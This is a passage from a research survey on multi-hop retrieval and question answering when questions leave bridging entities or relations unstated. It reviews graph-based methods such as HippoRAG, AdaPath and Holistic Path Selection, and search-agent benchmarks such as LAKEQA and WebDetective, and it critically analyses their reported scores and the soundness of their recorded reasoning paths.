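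where $T_{\text{links}}$ follows the links regardless of topic and $T_{\text{question}}$ favours linked statements that resemble the current sub-question. The statements that the walk visits most often rank highest. A statement can therefore rank well because it connects to the previous answer, even if it doesn't look much like the original question.

HyperProve answered 71.6% of MuSiQue questions correctly, as judged by a language model. The best competing system scored 67.2%, and a single embedding search with the same language model as HyperProve scored 51.5%. When Nguyen Phu and colleagues required an exact match with the recorded answer, HyperProve scored 42.8% and the same competitor scored 42.4%, so HyperProve's lead over other multi-step systems is uncertain.

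DeFT-RAG, BridgeRAG and HyperProve all use MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions mostly state their relations. To write the next sub-question, a model usually has to replace a description with a name and keep the stated relation. For example, the Terminator question, which already contains the word "spouse", becomes a question about Schwarzenegger's spouse.

The *Darlings* question comes closer to having a missing relation, because it doesn't mention that it was the performer's band that formed in the city. For the wind question, a model would have to supply a missing relation itself. A capable model may well do this, but none of the three papers tests its system on QASC or StrategyQA. Their results show that searching in steps finds unnamed bridges, but not how well it works when relations are unstated.

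### Following one path or finding one among many

Searching in steps can also fail when the first step has too many answers. In *HippoRAG*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024) give the example of finding a Stanford professor who researches Alzheimer's disease, which they call a path-finding question. The collection may describe thousands of Stanford professors and thousands of Alzheimer's researchers but have no single passage that mentions both facts about the right person.

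The *Darlings* question, in contrast, has only one possible bridge, the album's performer, so the system can find that person and go to the next step. A system that starts the Stanford question with "Who is a professor at Stanford?" gets thousands of possible bridges and no indication of which one to pursue.

HippoRAG searches from both ends at once. A language model first turns the passages into a graph of things and relations. When a question arrives, the system finds the things it names, here Stanford and Alzheimer's, and uses them as starting points for Personalized PageRank, a method that ranks points in a graph by how often a random walk visits them. At each step, the walk either moves along a link or jumps back to a starting point, with equal probability:

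$$\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\, s + \tfrac{1}{2}\, T^{\top} \pi$$

Here $s$ gives the probability of starting at each point, $T$ gives the probabilities of moving along the links, and $\pi$ is the share of time the walk spends at each point.

Suppose Stanford links to 1,000 professors, Alzheimer's links to 1,000 researchers, and only one person belongs to both groups. If the two starting points have equal weight and there are no other links, the walk visits that person twice as often as anyone else, because it can arrive from either Stanford or Alzheimer's. The system then ranks passages by how much they mention the most visited points.

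This method doesn't require specifying which relation to follow, so it could be useful for implicit questions. But the walk needs at least two known points to connect. The Stanford question provides them and also states both relations, so its difficulty comes from the number of candidates. An open version of the wind question provides only the heating of air. A walk from there would spread to everything connected with it, and wind would have no particular advantage. Adding the option "electricity production" would give the walk a second starting point, much as it helped the two-step search in QASC.

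Compared with the embedding search it was built on, the graph raised the share of needed passages found in the top five results from 68.2% to 89.1% on 2WikiMultihopQA, but only from 49.2% to 51.9% on MuSiQue. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues attribute part of the difference to 2WikiMultihopQA's focus on named things, which suits their method. They support their claim about path-finding questions with a case study, which is weaker evidence than a full test set.

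Longer chains remain difficult for this approach. In Kang and Li's tests, HippoRAG 2, a later version, found every needed passage for 53% of two-hop questions, but only 8% of three-hop questions and none of the four-hop ones. For the *Darlings* question, it found Kevin Drew but no passage about his band or Toronto. Choosing among many paths is even harder in large knowledge graphs, where a single point can have thousands of links.

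### Finding a document and opening it

In a very large collection, a system may find the right document and never read it. *LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,007 questions about roughly 40 million files from Wikipedia and the US government's open data site. A question needs about 13 documents on average. One question about elementary schools near a Brooklyn neighbourhood requires the system to combine school locations, class sizes and records of violent incidents.

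The questions state most of the relations in their intermediate steps, although Wang and colleagues describe those steps as implicit. Annotators wrote a chain of sub-questions and merged them into one question with the same meaning. They replaced words that would identify a file, so the question about schools mentions violent incidents but not the name of the dataset that records them. A system can therefore tell from the question what information to look for, but not which file contains it.

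The best model on the full set, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 32.9% of the questions correctly. Its searches returned 42.4% of the needed documents, but it opened only 13.0% of them. GPT-5.2 answered 18.4% correctly, found 38.9% of the documents and opened 6.0%. Every model in the test dates from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do considerably better.

On a smaller set of 135 questions, GPT-5.2's searches returned none of the needed datasets for 31. For another 56, at least one needed dataset appeared in the results, but the model opened none of the needed files. Better ranking might help with the first group. For the second, the model has to recognize that a file with an unhelpful name contains the next fact.

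In 49 of its 90 failures, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had examined at least one needed file and still gave a wrong answer. These questions need almost 15 documents on average, and it may not have opened the rest, so these failures don't necessarily show that it reasoned badly about complete evidence.

### How common are unnamed bridges?

Datasets for studying multi-hop retrieval contain many unnamed bridges because their creators put them there. In *PRISM*, Peng, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for such bridges in LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. Their search could follow links between events, such as one event causing another, but the system scored 83.1% with or without this feature.

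To find out why, two annotators labelled each of 50 questions drawn at random from the 282 multi-hop questions. In 72% of the sample, every needed part of the conversation shared a name or topic word with the question. Only 3 of the 50 questions (6%, 95% confidence interval 2.1% to 16.5%) needed facts whose sole connection was something the question did not name.

This suggests that an assistant searching past conversations would rarely need to find an unnamed bridge. But a name shared by a question and a passage is only weak evidence that search will find that passage. A speaker's name, such as Melanie, may appear throughout the conversation, so a question about her will share a word with many irrelevant passages. The system's top five results contained only 45.6% of the needed evidence for multi-hop questions, even though the annotators thought the evidence for most of those questions could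 be found using the questions' own words. LoCoMo is also a benchmark, so its questions may differ from those that people ask an assistant.

The 6% figure also leaves out unstated relations, because it counts only unnamed bridges. Peng and colleagues give the example "Why did Melanie switch from clarinet to violin?", where the evidence is that she attended a violin recital that moved her. The question and the evidence share "Melanie" and "violin", so this evidence would count as findable under the annotators' test. The reader still has to infer that being moved by a performance can make someone take up an instrument.

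## How much is lost when a knowledge graph question hides its path?

With a knowledge graph, researchers can measure the effect of unstated steps by asking about the same path in different words and comparing the scores. In the largest such test, describing the steps instead of naming them lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Leaving them out lowered it by another 11 or 12 points for two systems that search the graph. A newer set of questions, in which a short phrase can stand for up to six hops, shows where such searches go wrong. But some of its paths suggest the recorded answer without establishing it, so an answer marked wrong does not always reflect a reasoning failure.

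### One path, three wordings

Kim and colleagues released the question set BioStrat-QA with AdaPath in August 2026. It covers 4,568 paths of one to three hops through their medical graph, and GPT-5.4 wrote three questions about each path. One path runs from anterior plagiocephaly, a flattening at the front of the skull, to the gene CDC45 and then to a process that repairs broken DNA. The table gives the three questions, with the first two shortened.

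| Version | What it states | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Every step by name | Anterior plagiocephaly is associated with CDC45. Which DNA repair process does CDC45 interact with? |
| Paraphrased | The same steps in descriptive language | In anterior plagiocephaly, changes to a factor that starts genome copying may disrupt which DNA repair process? |
| Bare | Only the start and the kind of answer | Which DNA damage repair process is linked to anterior plagiocephaly? |

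The second version is the one that Kim and colleagues label "implicit", but only the bare version leaves the relations out.

The next table shows the percentage of test questions that three systems answered correctly. All three used Llama-3.1-70B. In Plan-on-Graph, an earlier system, the language model chooses which relations to follow at each hop and can correct those choices.

| System | Explicit | Paraphrased | Bare |
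|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no graph | 39.4 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 44.7 | 43.1 | 31.8 |
| AdaPath | 71.3 | 68.5 | 56.5 |

Paraphrasing reduced performance only slightly because a model can usually recognize a gene or a drug from its description. Once the description was removed, Plan-on-Graph did worse than the same model without the graph, so its searches were leading it to wrong answers.

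One-hop questions, which make up 37% of the test, raise these averages for Plan-on-Graph. On the two- and three-hop questions alone, it scored about 22% on the explicit version, 23% on the paraphrased version and 13% on the bare version. The model without the graph did better on all three, scoring 35%, 38% and 33%, even though the explicit version names every step. Plan-on-Graph did worse partly because each node in this graph has 125 edges on average, compared with 18 in a graph of Amazon products, so a search has many more chances to follow a wrong edge.

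Paraphrasing sometimes hurts performance almost as much as omitting the steps. On three-hop questions, AdaPath lost 8 points from paraphrasing and another 10 from omission. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test on Hetionet, a different medical graph, the pattern reversed, and paraphrasing caused most of the loss. AdaPath scored 78.0% on explicit questions, 68.8% on paraphrased ones and 67.4% on bare ones, while Plan-on-Graph lost 13.5 points from paraphrasing and only 2 more from omission. These percentages are consistent with a test of only about 140 questions, so chance may explain some of the difference between the two graphs.

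Even the bare questions describe the answer, so GPT-5.4 could use that description in all three versions. One bare question asks which disease with a rapid, irregular rhythm in the heart's upper chambers is associated with neurodevelopmental delay. The description of the rhythm is enough to identify atrial fibrillation without the rest of the question. If the questions had given only the type of answer, such as "disease", omitting the path would probably have reduced performance more.

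The two large models in the test, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, are also old, since both date from 2024. Madhwal and colleagues found that stronger models gain little from being given a question's steps, so a current model might also lose less when the steps are missing. BioStrat-QA does not yet have results that would settle this.

### Borrowing the steps from other questions

AdaPath gets the missing relations from training questions with known answers. For each of these questions, it does the following:

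1. It runs two random walks through the graph, one from the starting point and one from the answer. Both favor lines that resemble the question's wording.
2. It keeps the 150 points that both walks visit often.
3. It finds the best few paths of each length through those points.
4. It removes the names from each path and stores the remaining template.

The second step uses the score

$$\rho(v) = \pi_{\text{start}}(v) \cdot \pi_{\text{answer}}(v)$$

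where each $\pi$ is the share of time that one walk spends at point $v$. Multiplying the two shares means that a point near only one end scores low.

One path in BioStrat-QA goes from delayed tooth eruption to a gene, then to a drug that targets the gene, then to high blood lipids, which the drug treats. Its template lists the entity types, symptom → gene → drug → disease, and the relation for each hop. For a new question, AdaPath finds the five most similar training questions that start from the same type of entity and uses their templates. The language model predicts the answer type and the number of hops, which rules out some templates, and the search follows only edges that fit the remaining ones. If a question mentions a symptom and asks for a disease, the search can therefore go through genes and drugs that the question doesn't mention.

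AdaPath needs answered questions about the same graph that involve the same kinds of chain. BioStrat-QA guarantees this, because Kim and colleagues generated all its questions from 60 templates that the training and test sets share. No specific path appears in both sets, so AdaPath can't copy answers, but it doesn't have to find a new kind of chain. If no template fits a question, the search continues without guidance.

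Kim and colleagues tested how much the borrowed templates matter by removing them. The figures are again for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Source of the templates | Explicit | Paraphrased | Bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 71.3 | 68.5 | 56.5 |
| The language model's own plan | 64.2 | 59.2 | 43.7 |
| None | 55.8 | 54.0 | 47.0 |

The model's own plans raised its score by 8 points when the question named the steps. When the question did not name them, the plans were slightly worse than no plan, though with Qwen they were slightly better. In either case, these models could turn stated steps into a plan but could not reliably work out unstated ones.

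It is less clear how well the templates would work on questions that people write. On 98 human-written questions about the same graph, AdaPath scored 43.9% and Plan-on-Graph 40.8%. The 95% confidence interval for AdaPath's lead runs from −7 to 13 points.

*Implicit Relation Linking for Question Answering over Knowledge Graph* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an older method that learns to make a similar substitution, matching a single phrase in a question to a chain of relations in the graph. The paper first appeared in May 2022, though a copy was posted in November 2026. One of its examples asks where the anime series *Dragonaut: The Resonance* is from. DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia, has no direct link from the series to Japan, so the method has to replace "from" with "publisher" followed by "country".

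The program lists the chains of up to two hops, keeps the 30 whose relation names most resemble the phrase, and ranks them in two ways. One compares the meanings of the words. The other represents each relation as a set of rotations, with angles learned from the graph. Following two relations means turning by one angle and then the other:

$$\theta_{\text{chain}} = \theta_1 + \theta_2$$

If "birthplace" followed by "country" produces nearly the same total rotation as "nationality", the program can use the chain in place of "nationality" even though the words differ.

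Zhao and colleagues tested this on 400 questions that need such two-hop substitutions. Their method reached an F1 score of 0.43, compared with 0.26 for the best competing method. Many of these questions state a relation, as in "What is Claire Stansfield's nationality?", and are implicit only because DBpedia lacks the direct fact. The substitution can give a wrong answer, since some people are not citizens of the country where they were born.

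### Four hops in "family history"

A phrase can stand for a much longer chain. Jo and Choi (2026), in *HiddenPathQA*, give the example "Which condition could Andrew have due to family history?" Their path through the graph is

Andrew → *father* → his father → *father* → his grandfather → *medical condition* → a disease → *subclass of* → hereditary disorder

Neither "father" nor "subclass of" appears in the question. Jo and Choi say that "medical condition" doesn't appear either, although the question contains "condition". That overlap does little to help the search, because it matches the third relation and the search has to begin with the first.

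HiddenPathQA, released in November 2026, has 1,055 multiple-choice questions of this kind, with two to six hops each. Jo and Choi sampled paths from Wikidata and had GPT-5-mini pick those that a short everyday question could summarize without naming the relations. The model then wrote the questions. Jo and Choi reviewed 7,615 of them by hand and kept about one in seven. They discarded any question whose start and answer were directly linked in Wikidata.

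They use the Andrew question to explain how three common kinds of search fail. In a hop-by-hop search, the language model sees the relations that leave the current point and picks those that look promising. At Andrew, "father" looks reasonable because the question mentions family. At Andrew's father, nothing in the question suggests choosing "father" again. The model has already followed a family relation, so it moves on to "medical condition" or "cause of death" and never reaches the grandfather.

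Jo and Choi traced a real failure of this type in Think-on-Graph, another hop-by-hop system. On a question that also required "father" twice, it reached the first relatives, correctly rated the information as insufficient, then ran out of candidates at the second hop and answered "None". This failure is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the log doesn't record which relations the model chose at that hop.

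A second kind of system plans the whole chain first and then looks for matching relations. For Andrew, it might interpret "family history" as a medical term and plan to follow "medical condition" from Andrew. It then searches for Andrew's own illnesses, and no later step revises the plan.

A clearer example comes from the log of one such system, KARPA, which was asked "Through which economic sector does habitat fragmentation most plausibly relate to the economy?" The recorded path goes through "has cause" to agriculture. KARPA had "has cause" among its 25 available relations, but its plan used a relation about sustainable development goals. None of the chains it retrieved contained agriculture. It answered "construction and services sectors", which was not one of the options, and a final matching step changed this to "restoration".

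The third approach ranks individual facts by how closely they resemble the question. "Family history" is closer to "family name" than to "father", so facts about Andrew's surname displace facts about his relatives. In a similar question about Luise von der Pfalz, a 17th-century German noblewoman, the recorded path leads through her father and grandmother to her great-grandfather, James VI and I, who had gout. KAPING, which uses this approach, retrieved the first two hops. Its other top results included the fact that the name Luise uses the Latin script. It retrieved nothing about James or gout and answered "None".

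All three systems commit to a choice before they can check where it leads. A person looking over the family tree would notice that one relative had a hereditary disease and then understand why "family history" fits.

### Comparing whole chains

Jo and Choi's remedy, Holistic Path Selection, gives the language model complete chains to compare. If $r_1, \dots, r_d$ are the relations in a chain and $Q$ is the question, a hop-by-hop search estimates

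$$P(r_1, \dots, r_d \mid Q) \approx \prod_{t=1}^{d} P(r_t \mid Q, \text{current point, its relations})$$

One low probability in this product can eliminate the right chain. "Father" gets a low probability at the second hop because nothing in the question calls for it there. Holistic Path Selection instead estimates

$$P(r_1, \dots, r_d \mid Q, C)$$

where $C$ is the set of all chains that leave the starting point.

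The model is first given these chains with each entity replaced by its type, such as human → father → human, and picks up to five. It is then given the real paths that match and again picks up to five. It gets the answer options only after that. The FlatHolistic version presents chains of every length together, while TieredHolistic starts with short chains and moves to longer ones as long as the model is uncertain.

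The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the columns marked "codes", Jo and Choi replaced names with meaningless labels.

| System | Qwen3-32B, names | Qwen3-32B, codes | GPT-5-mini, names | GPT-5-mini, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no graph | 64.6 | 25.3 | 69.1 | 23.1 |
| KARPA | 40.1 | 28.0 | 44.3 | 36.0 |
| FiDeLiS | 42.7 | 31.1 | 46.6 | 34.9 |
| Think-on-Graph | 50.2 | 29.0 | 55.1 | 32.4 |
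| Plan-on-Graph | 66.4 | 47.3 | 65.7 | 37.7 |
| R2-KG | 64.7 | 47.5 | 66.6 | 40.9 |
| KAPING | 69.1 | 45.4 | 70.1 | 41.7 |
| TieredHolistic | 74.9 | 56.0 | 82.5 | 59.6 |
| FlatHolistic | 78.5 | 56.3 | 74.0 | 51.5 |
| Model given the recorded path | 96.5 | 91.7 | 97.9 | 90.1 |

Jo and Choi report a gain of 8.8 to 17.9 points over the best of the six earlier systems, using whichever of their two versions did better in each column of results. On its own, TieredHolistic beat the best earlier system in every column by 5.8 to 17.9 points, and FlatHolistic did so by 3.9 to 9.8. Both versions also recovered more of the recorded paths. With Qwen3-32B, FlatHolistic's paths had an F1 score of 66.9 out of 100, compared with 49.2 for R2-KG, the best of the earlier systems.

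Both models ran with little or no reasoning before each answer, so the table doesn't show how well a hop-by-hop search would work with a model that reasoned more before each choice. GPT-5-mini also wrote the questions from the paths, which may make it better than other models at recognizing those paths. This could be one reason TieredHolistic gained so much more with GPT-5-mini than with Qwen.

These scores don't isolate the effect of the wording, because HiddenPathQA has no explicit version of each question. Jo and Choi therefore took 100 questions each from MetaQA and ComplexWebQuestions, which mostly state the relations, and reworded them to hide the relations. They also used newer models, and the rewording still reduced the accuracy of hop-by-hop search with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. On the ComplexWebQuestions sample, Plan-on-Graph's accuracy fell from 91% to 82%, while FlatHolistic's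 fell from 99% to 98%. The model without a graph fell from 81% to 77%.

The rewording was milder than in HiddenPathQA. For example, "directed by" became the "creative mind behind" a film, which still describes the relation. On MetaQA, this kind of change lowered Plan-on-Graph's score by 9 to 21 points, depending on the model. Together with the Hetionet results, this suggests that the drop from paraphrasing depends heavily on how much a system relies on matching words.

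### The number of chains

Comparing every chain is practical only when there are few chains. If each node has $b$ relations, there can be as many as $b^d$ chains of $d$ hops. With 10 relations per node, that is up to 1,000 chains for three hops and a million for six.

Jo and Choi avoided this growth by thinning the graph. For each question, they built a small graph in which each point had at most 10 outgoing lines in the first two hops, 6 in the next two and 2 in the last two. This allows at most 14,400 six-hop paths from one starting point. The question about Luise had 958 paths and the one about habitat fragmentation had 2,041. They also made sure each small graph contained the recorded path, a guarantee that a system working on all of Wikidata would not have.

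Every system searched the same small graphs, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the results don't show how much computation Holistic Path Selection would need on a full graph. In the medical graph behind BioStrat-QA, 125 lines per point would give roughly 2 million three-hop paths. Many would share the same relations, so there would be far fewer distinct chains, but a model might still have to read thousands. Jo and Choi's prompts can divide a long list into batches and combine the selections, but then the model no longer compares all the chains at once, which was the point of the method. Jo and Choi don't report the method's running time or how much text it processes.

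### What remains without the names

The version with codes tests how much the systems rely on memory. Jo and Choi replaced names such as "thalidomide" with codes such as "E_0321" in both the question and the graph. They kept the relations and the types, so entities were still marked as, for example, drugs or diseases.

Without a graph, accuracy fell from about two thirds to about one quarter. Always choosing option (b) would have scored 26%, so the model was doing no better than guessing. Its earlier success therefore came from recognizing the names in the question or the options. In the question about Luise's risk of an inherited disorder, the named options are gout, scarlet fever, leprosy and cystitis. The last three are usually infections, so someone who had never heard of Luise could choose gout.

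Every system with a graph lost fewer points than that, and the holistic versions still scored highest. But they lost 19 to 23 points, so some of their original score also depended on familiar names. The comparison may slightly favor them. In this version, the model was instructed in their final prompt to treat a code that appeared both on a path and in an answer option as direct evidence for that option. Jo and Choi left the other systems' prompts essentially unchanged, so those systems may not have had the same hint.

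### Do the recorded paths justify their answers?

One HiddenPathQA question is "For which condition does irbesartan have established clinical benefit?" The recorded path says that irbesartan interacts with a receptor for the hormone angiotensin II, that the gene AGTR1 encodes this receptor, and that AGTR1 has a genetic association with high blood pressure. The answer, high blood pressure, is correct. But the path does not establish it:

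$$\text{interacts}(d, p) \wedge \text{encodes}(g, p) \wedge \text{associated}(g, s) \not\Rightarrow \text{treats}(d, s)$$

Here $d$ is a drug, $p$ a protein, $g$ a gene and $s$ a disease. Irbesartan and angiotensin II act on the same receptor, so the same chain leads from each of them to high blood pressure. But irbesartan blocks the receptor, while angiotensin II activates it and is given to patients in shock to *raise* their blood pressure. The relation "interacts with" doesn't distinguish blocking from activating.

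Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* that a drug mechanism with genetic support is 2.6 times as likely to get from first human trials to the market as one without it. But they also found that, of 1,147 drug targets that had reached human trials for some disease and had a genetic association with at least one disease, developers had pursued only 373 for an associated disease. For the other 774, a graph could contain the whole chain from drug to disease even though no one had pursued that use.

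This composition rule is weaker than most. For 2WikiMultihopQA, Ho and colleagues kept only the conclusions that were confirmed in Wikidata. Jo and Choi instead removed such conclusions. For example, they rejected a question about thalidomide because Wikidata already had a direct statement that the drug treats multiple myeloma. This prevents one-hop answers, but it leaves drug questions whose conclusions have no direct confirmation in the graph. Those questions depend on the chain and on a manual review by researchers in AI, not medicine.

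Other paths have different gaps. One question asks whether changes to the gene MBNL1 would affect men or women more severely. The path links the gene to myotonic dystrophy, which Wikidata lists under diseases of the male reproductive system, and the recorded answer is men. But myotonic dystrophy affects both sexes, and the category doesn't show which sex it affects more severely. The path to gout is better, since a family history can raise a person's risk, although one great-grandfather with gout is weak evidence.

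BioStrat-QA has the same weakness. Its path from neurodevelopmental delay to atrial fibrillation goes through a gene associated with the delay and a heart drug that targets the gene's product. Each step may be true, but the chain gives no reason to think the two conditions are related. Nine biomedical experts did rate AdaPath's reasoning 4.3 out of 5 for both validity and relevance, but they saw only ten questions.

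Models that received the recorded path scored nearly perfectly, but a model can often get the right answer by choosing the option that appears on the path. Their scores therefore don't settle whether the graph can answer the questions either, though Jo and Choi take them as evidence that it can. Every HiddenPathQA question also offers "None" as an option. A reader who decided that a genetic association does not show that irbesartan works, and who had no other information about the drug, could reasonably choose "None" and be marked wrong.

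## Can search agents find a chain that the question does not hint at?

In late 2025, the best search agents correctly answered about half of the questions in a dataset written to give no hint of the chain. The paper that introduced the dataset concluded that agents can follow a path they are given but cannot discover one. The evidence that they cannot discover one is mixed, because the agents often had all the facts they needed and still answered wrongly. Other datasets provide the evidence that agents can follow a given path.

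A search agent is a language model that can repeatedly run searches and open pages before it answers. The graph systems in the previous section could list the relations leading from each point, but an agent reading ordinary text has no such list.

### Three ways to ask about one man

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced the set, WebDetective, in *Demystifying Deep Search* in October 2025. They sort multi-hop questions by how much the wording reveals. Their three examples have the same answer, the former footballer Graham Cornes. The second is shortened here.

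| Kind of question | Example | Typical dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Path-hinting | "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" | HotpotQA |
| Specification-hinting | Which radio presenter and former footballer is at least 20 years older than his wife, a 2007 Labor candidate? | BrowseComp |
| Hint-free | "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" | WebDetective |

The first question is explicit because it names all three relations. The second describes the answer by its attributes. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions of this second kind, and *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that people wrote them to be hard to solve but easy to check. Each clue states a relation, so the main difficulty is finding the one person who fits every clue, as with the Stanford professor who studies Alzheimer's disease.

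The third question also states a relation, "father", and would probably take one hop on the real Wikipedia. It becomes implicit only because Song and colleagues remove the direct fact from the source. The agent then has to go from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to Nicole's husband Graham.

### Removing the direct link

Song and colleagues built each question as follows:

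1. They took a simple question about one Wikipedia page whose answer was the subject of another page.
2. They deleted the direct link between the two pages and found the shortest remaining chain of links.
3. From each page in the chain, they took the sentence that contains the link to the next page. These sentences are the evidence.
4. They had a language model, Qwen3-235B, try the question with different amounts of evidence.

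If $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $E$ the set of evidence sentences, the question passed only if

$$\text{LM}(q) \neq a, \qquad \text{LM}(q, E) = a, \qquad \text{LM}(q, E \setminus \{e_i\}) \neq a \ \text{ for every } e_i \in E$$

A chain of links passed the test only if the model couldn't answer the question without evidence, answered it correctly with all the evidence, and failed again when any one sentence was missing. Most chains fail this test because they have nothing to do with the question. For example, a chain that connects two people through their universities doesn't show that one is the other's father.

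About 450 questions passed. Song and colleagues had two researchers review them by hand, and the researchers kept 200. They rejected the others for gaps in the logic, evidence that missed the point of the question, or wording that hinted at the path. Of the final questions, 86% need two or three hops.

An agent could still skip the chain by searching for a later page directly. To prevent this, Song and colleagues mask the names along the chain, so that the agent can discover each one only by opening the page before it. Nicole's name stays hidden until the agent opens Chad's page, and Graham's until it opens Nicole's.

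These checks have two weaknesses. They show what Qwen3-235B could not answer from memory, but other models may know more. They also treat a plausible inference as sufficient evidence. The Cornes question relies on the rule

$$\text{brother}(k, c) \wedge \text{stepmother}(c, n) \wedge \text{husband}(n, g) \Rightarrow \text{father}(k, g)$$

The rule fails if the brothers have different fathers, or if the stepmother has since remarried. It gives the right answer for this family, but an agent with only these three facts can't be sure of that. The path-hinting version avoids the problem because it asks only for the husband. The hint-free version requires the agent to find the steps and also to accept an inference that a careful reader might question.

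### Having the evidence and using it

Song and colleagues tested 25 models, allowing each up to 40 searches or page visits per question. OpenAI's o3-Pro answered 56.0% of the questions correctly, GPT-5 and Grok-4 each answered 50.5%, and Claude Opus 4.1 answered 44.5%. With 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about ±7 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

They also measured whether each agent had the evidence it needed. An agent gets credit for a fact in the chain if it opened the page containing it. If it didn't open the page, the model can still get credit by completing a sentence from memory, such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___". Knowledge sufficiency is the share of questions for which the agent has credit for the whole chain, or has read other pages that support the answer. GPT-5 reached 79%.

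A second measure, knowledge utilisation, is an F1 score for using that evidence:

$$F1 = \frac{2\,|C|}{|S| + |A|}$$

where $S$ is the set of questions with sufficient evidence, $A$ is the set the agent tried to answer, and $C$ is the set with sufficient evidence and a correct answer. GPT-5 scored 49.6%. This doesn't mean that it used its evidence half the time, because every answer it gave without sufficient evidence also lowers the score, even if the answer was right.

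The published percentages are precise enough to recover the number of questions behind them:

| Evidence and outcome | o3-Pro | GPT-5 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, correct | 83 | 88 | 84 |
| Sufficient, wrong | 56 | 69 | 34 |
| Sufficient, declined to answer | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| Insufficient, correct | 29 | 13 | 17 |
| Insufficient, wrong | 26 | 27 | 16 |
| Insufficient, declined to answer | 3 | 2 | 19 |

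GPT-5 had sufficient evidence for 158 questions and answered 88 of them (56%) correctly. GPT-5 and Grok-4 got the same number right overall, but GPT-5 gave 96 wrong answers and Grok-4 gave 50, because Grok-4 declined to answer far more often. o3-Pro correctly answered half of the questions for which it supposedly lacked evidence. It may have remembered or guessed those answers, or inferred them by combining memory and search in a way the measure doesn't capture.

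### Did the agents fail to find the path?

Song and colleagues draw two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. They write that systems "fail when required to discover" reasoning paths. They also conclude, and repeat in their 2026 conference slides, that the main problem is synthesis, meaning that many agents find enough evidence but don't combine it into an answer. If agents mostly failed to find the path, we would expect low knowledge sufficiency, but GPT-5's was 79%.

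They support the second conclusion by comparing that 79% with GPT-5's "generation score" of 23%. But the generation score averages utilisation with a similar score for declining when evidence is missing, then multiplies the result by knowledge sufficiency. An agent that used GPT-5's evidence perfectly but never declined would score only 35%. Much of the gap between 79% and 23% therefore comes from the formula.

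Knowledge sufficiency also doesn't prove that an agent found the path. The sentence "Kane Cornes has brother ___" supplies the relation that the question left out. A model may complete it correctly even if it never identified Kane's brother as relevant during its search. Some failures counted as poor synthesis could therefore be failures to identify the right step.

In another test, Song and colleagues gave each model only the pages from the chain that it had opened, without the rest of its search history. GPT-5 had not answered 70 questions correctly despite having sufficient evidence, and in this test it answered 52 of them correctly. It could evidently combine the facts for those 52 questions. Earlier, either the other material had distracted it or it hadn't recognized which facts belonged together. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because removing the irrelevant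 pages also reveals which pages matter.

Masking may have caused some failures too. An agent would expect a well-known footballer's page to name a father who was also a well-known footballer, so if the name is missing, it may reasonably conclude that the answer isn't there. Song and colleagues describe agents that gave up after a few failed searches, sometimes after finding Chad but before opening his page. They also found that agents could not tell a masked name from one they had not yet searched for. Real sources have gaps, so persistence is useful, but a person's name is rarely missing from every page except one.

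Better record-keeping helped somewhat. EvidenceLoop has several agents search in parallel, store what they find in a numbered record, and check each claim in a proposed answer against it. Without any hint about the path, this raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 20.0% to 25.0%, or ten more correct answers.

### What happens when agents get help?

The most direct test would be to ask the same 200 questions in their path-hinting form, with the same names masked, but Song and colleagues don't report doing this. Scores on other datasets are a poor substitute, because the questions differ in more than their hints. According to Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a collection of published scores, GPT-5 had reached 54.9% on BrowseComp and o3 49.7% by November 2025. On WebDetective, GPT-5 scored 50.5% and o3 scored 53.5%, so o3 did not score lower without the hints. Tongyi DeepResearch,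 however, scored 43.4% on BrowseComp and 18.5% on WebDetective.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, come closer to the missing comparison by giving agents different amounts of help with the same 1,608 questions. The questions are about invented future events, so the models can't already know the answers. A language model acts as the search engine and writes news snippets based on a fixed list of facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

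| Agent | All facts supplied | Search with advice | Search without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindWatcher 32B | 85.0 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.5 | 40.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.0 | 27.2 | 18.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 83.4 | 19.1 | 7.4 |

The advice was to search for one property of one thing at a time. It included examples of decomposition, but not the steps for the question the agent had to answer. It raised accuracy by 6 to 12 points. Part of that gain may be specific to this test, because the simulated search engine returns only noise for queries about several things at once.

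Supplying the facts helped much more, though they reveal much of the plan, as StrategyQA's matched paragraphs did. Agents also tended to stop searching too early. Without advice, Qwen3-32B made about two searches per question, even on questions that depended on 11 or more facts.

Hints about where to look have a smaller effect. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) added phrases such as "by checking the referenced user's actual comments" to web tasks. Agents' investigation accuracy rose by 3.2 points on Wikipedia, 9.0 on Reddit and 16.0 on a shopping site. Their final decisions improved less consistently, so here too, reaching the right page was only part of the difficulty.

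The strongest support for separating discovery from execution comes from outside search. In *Visual Cipher Bench* (2026), a set of picture puzzles, stating the hidden rule raised accuracy from 12.2% to 51.1%. On puzzles where the solver has to infer the rule from examples, accuracy rose from zero to 85.2%, so the models could apply a rule they could not find. But it is much harder to guess a rule invented for one puzzle than to see that a brother is relevant to a question about a father. For unstated relations, the paired explicit and bare questions about the medical graph remain better evidence, and the loss there was smaller.

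### Newer agents

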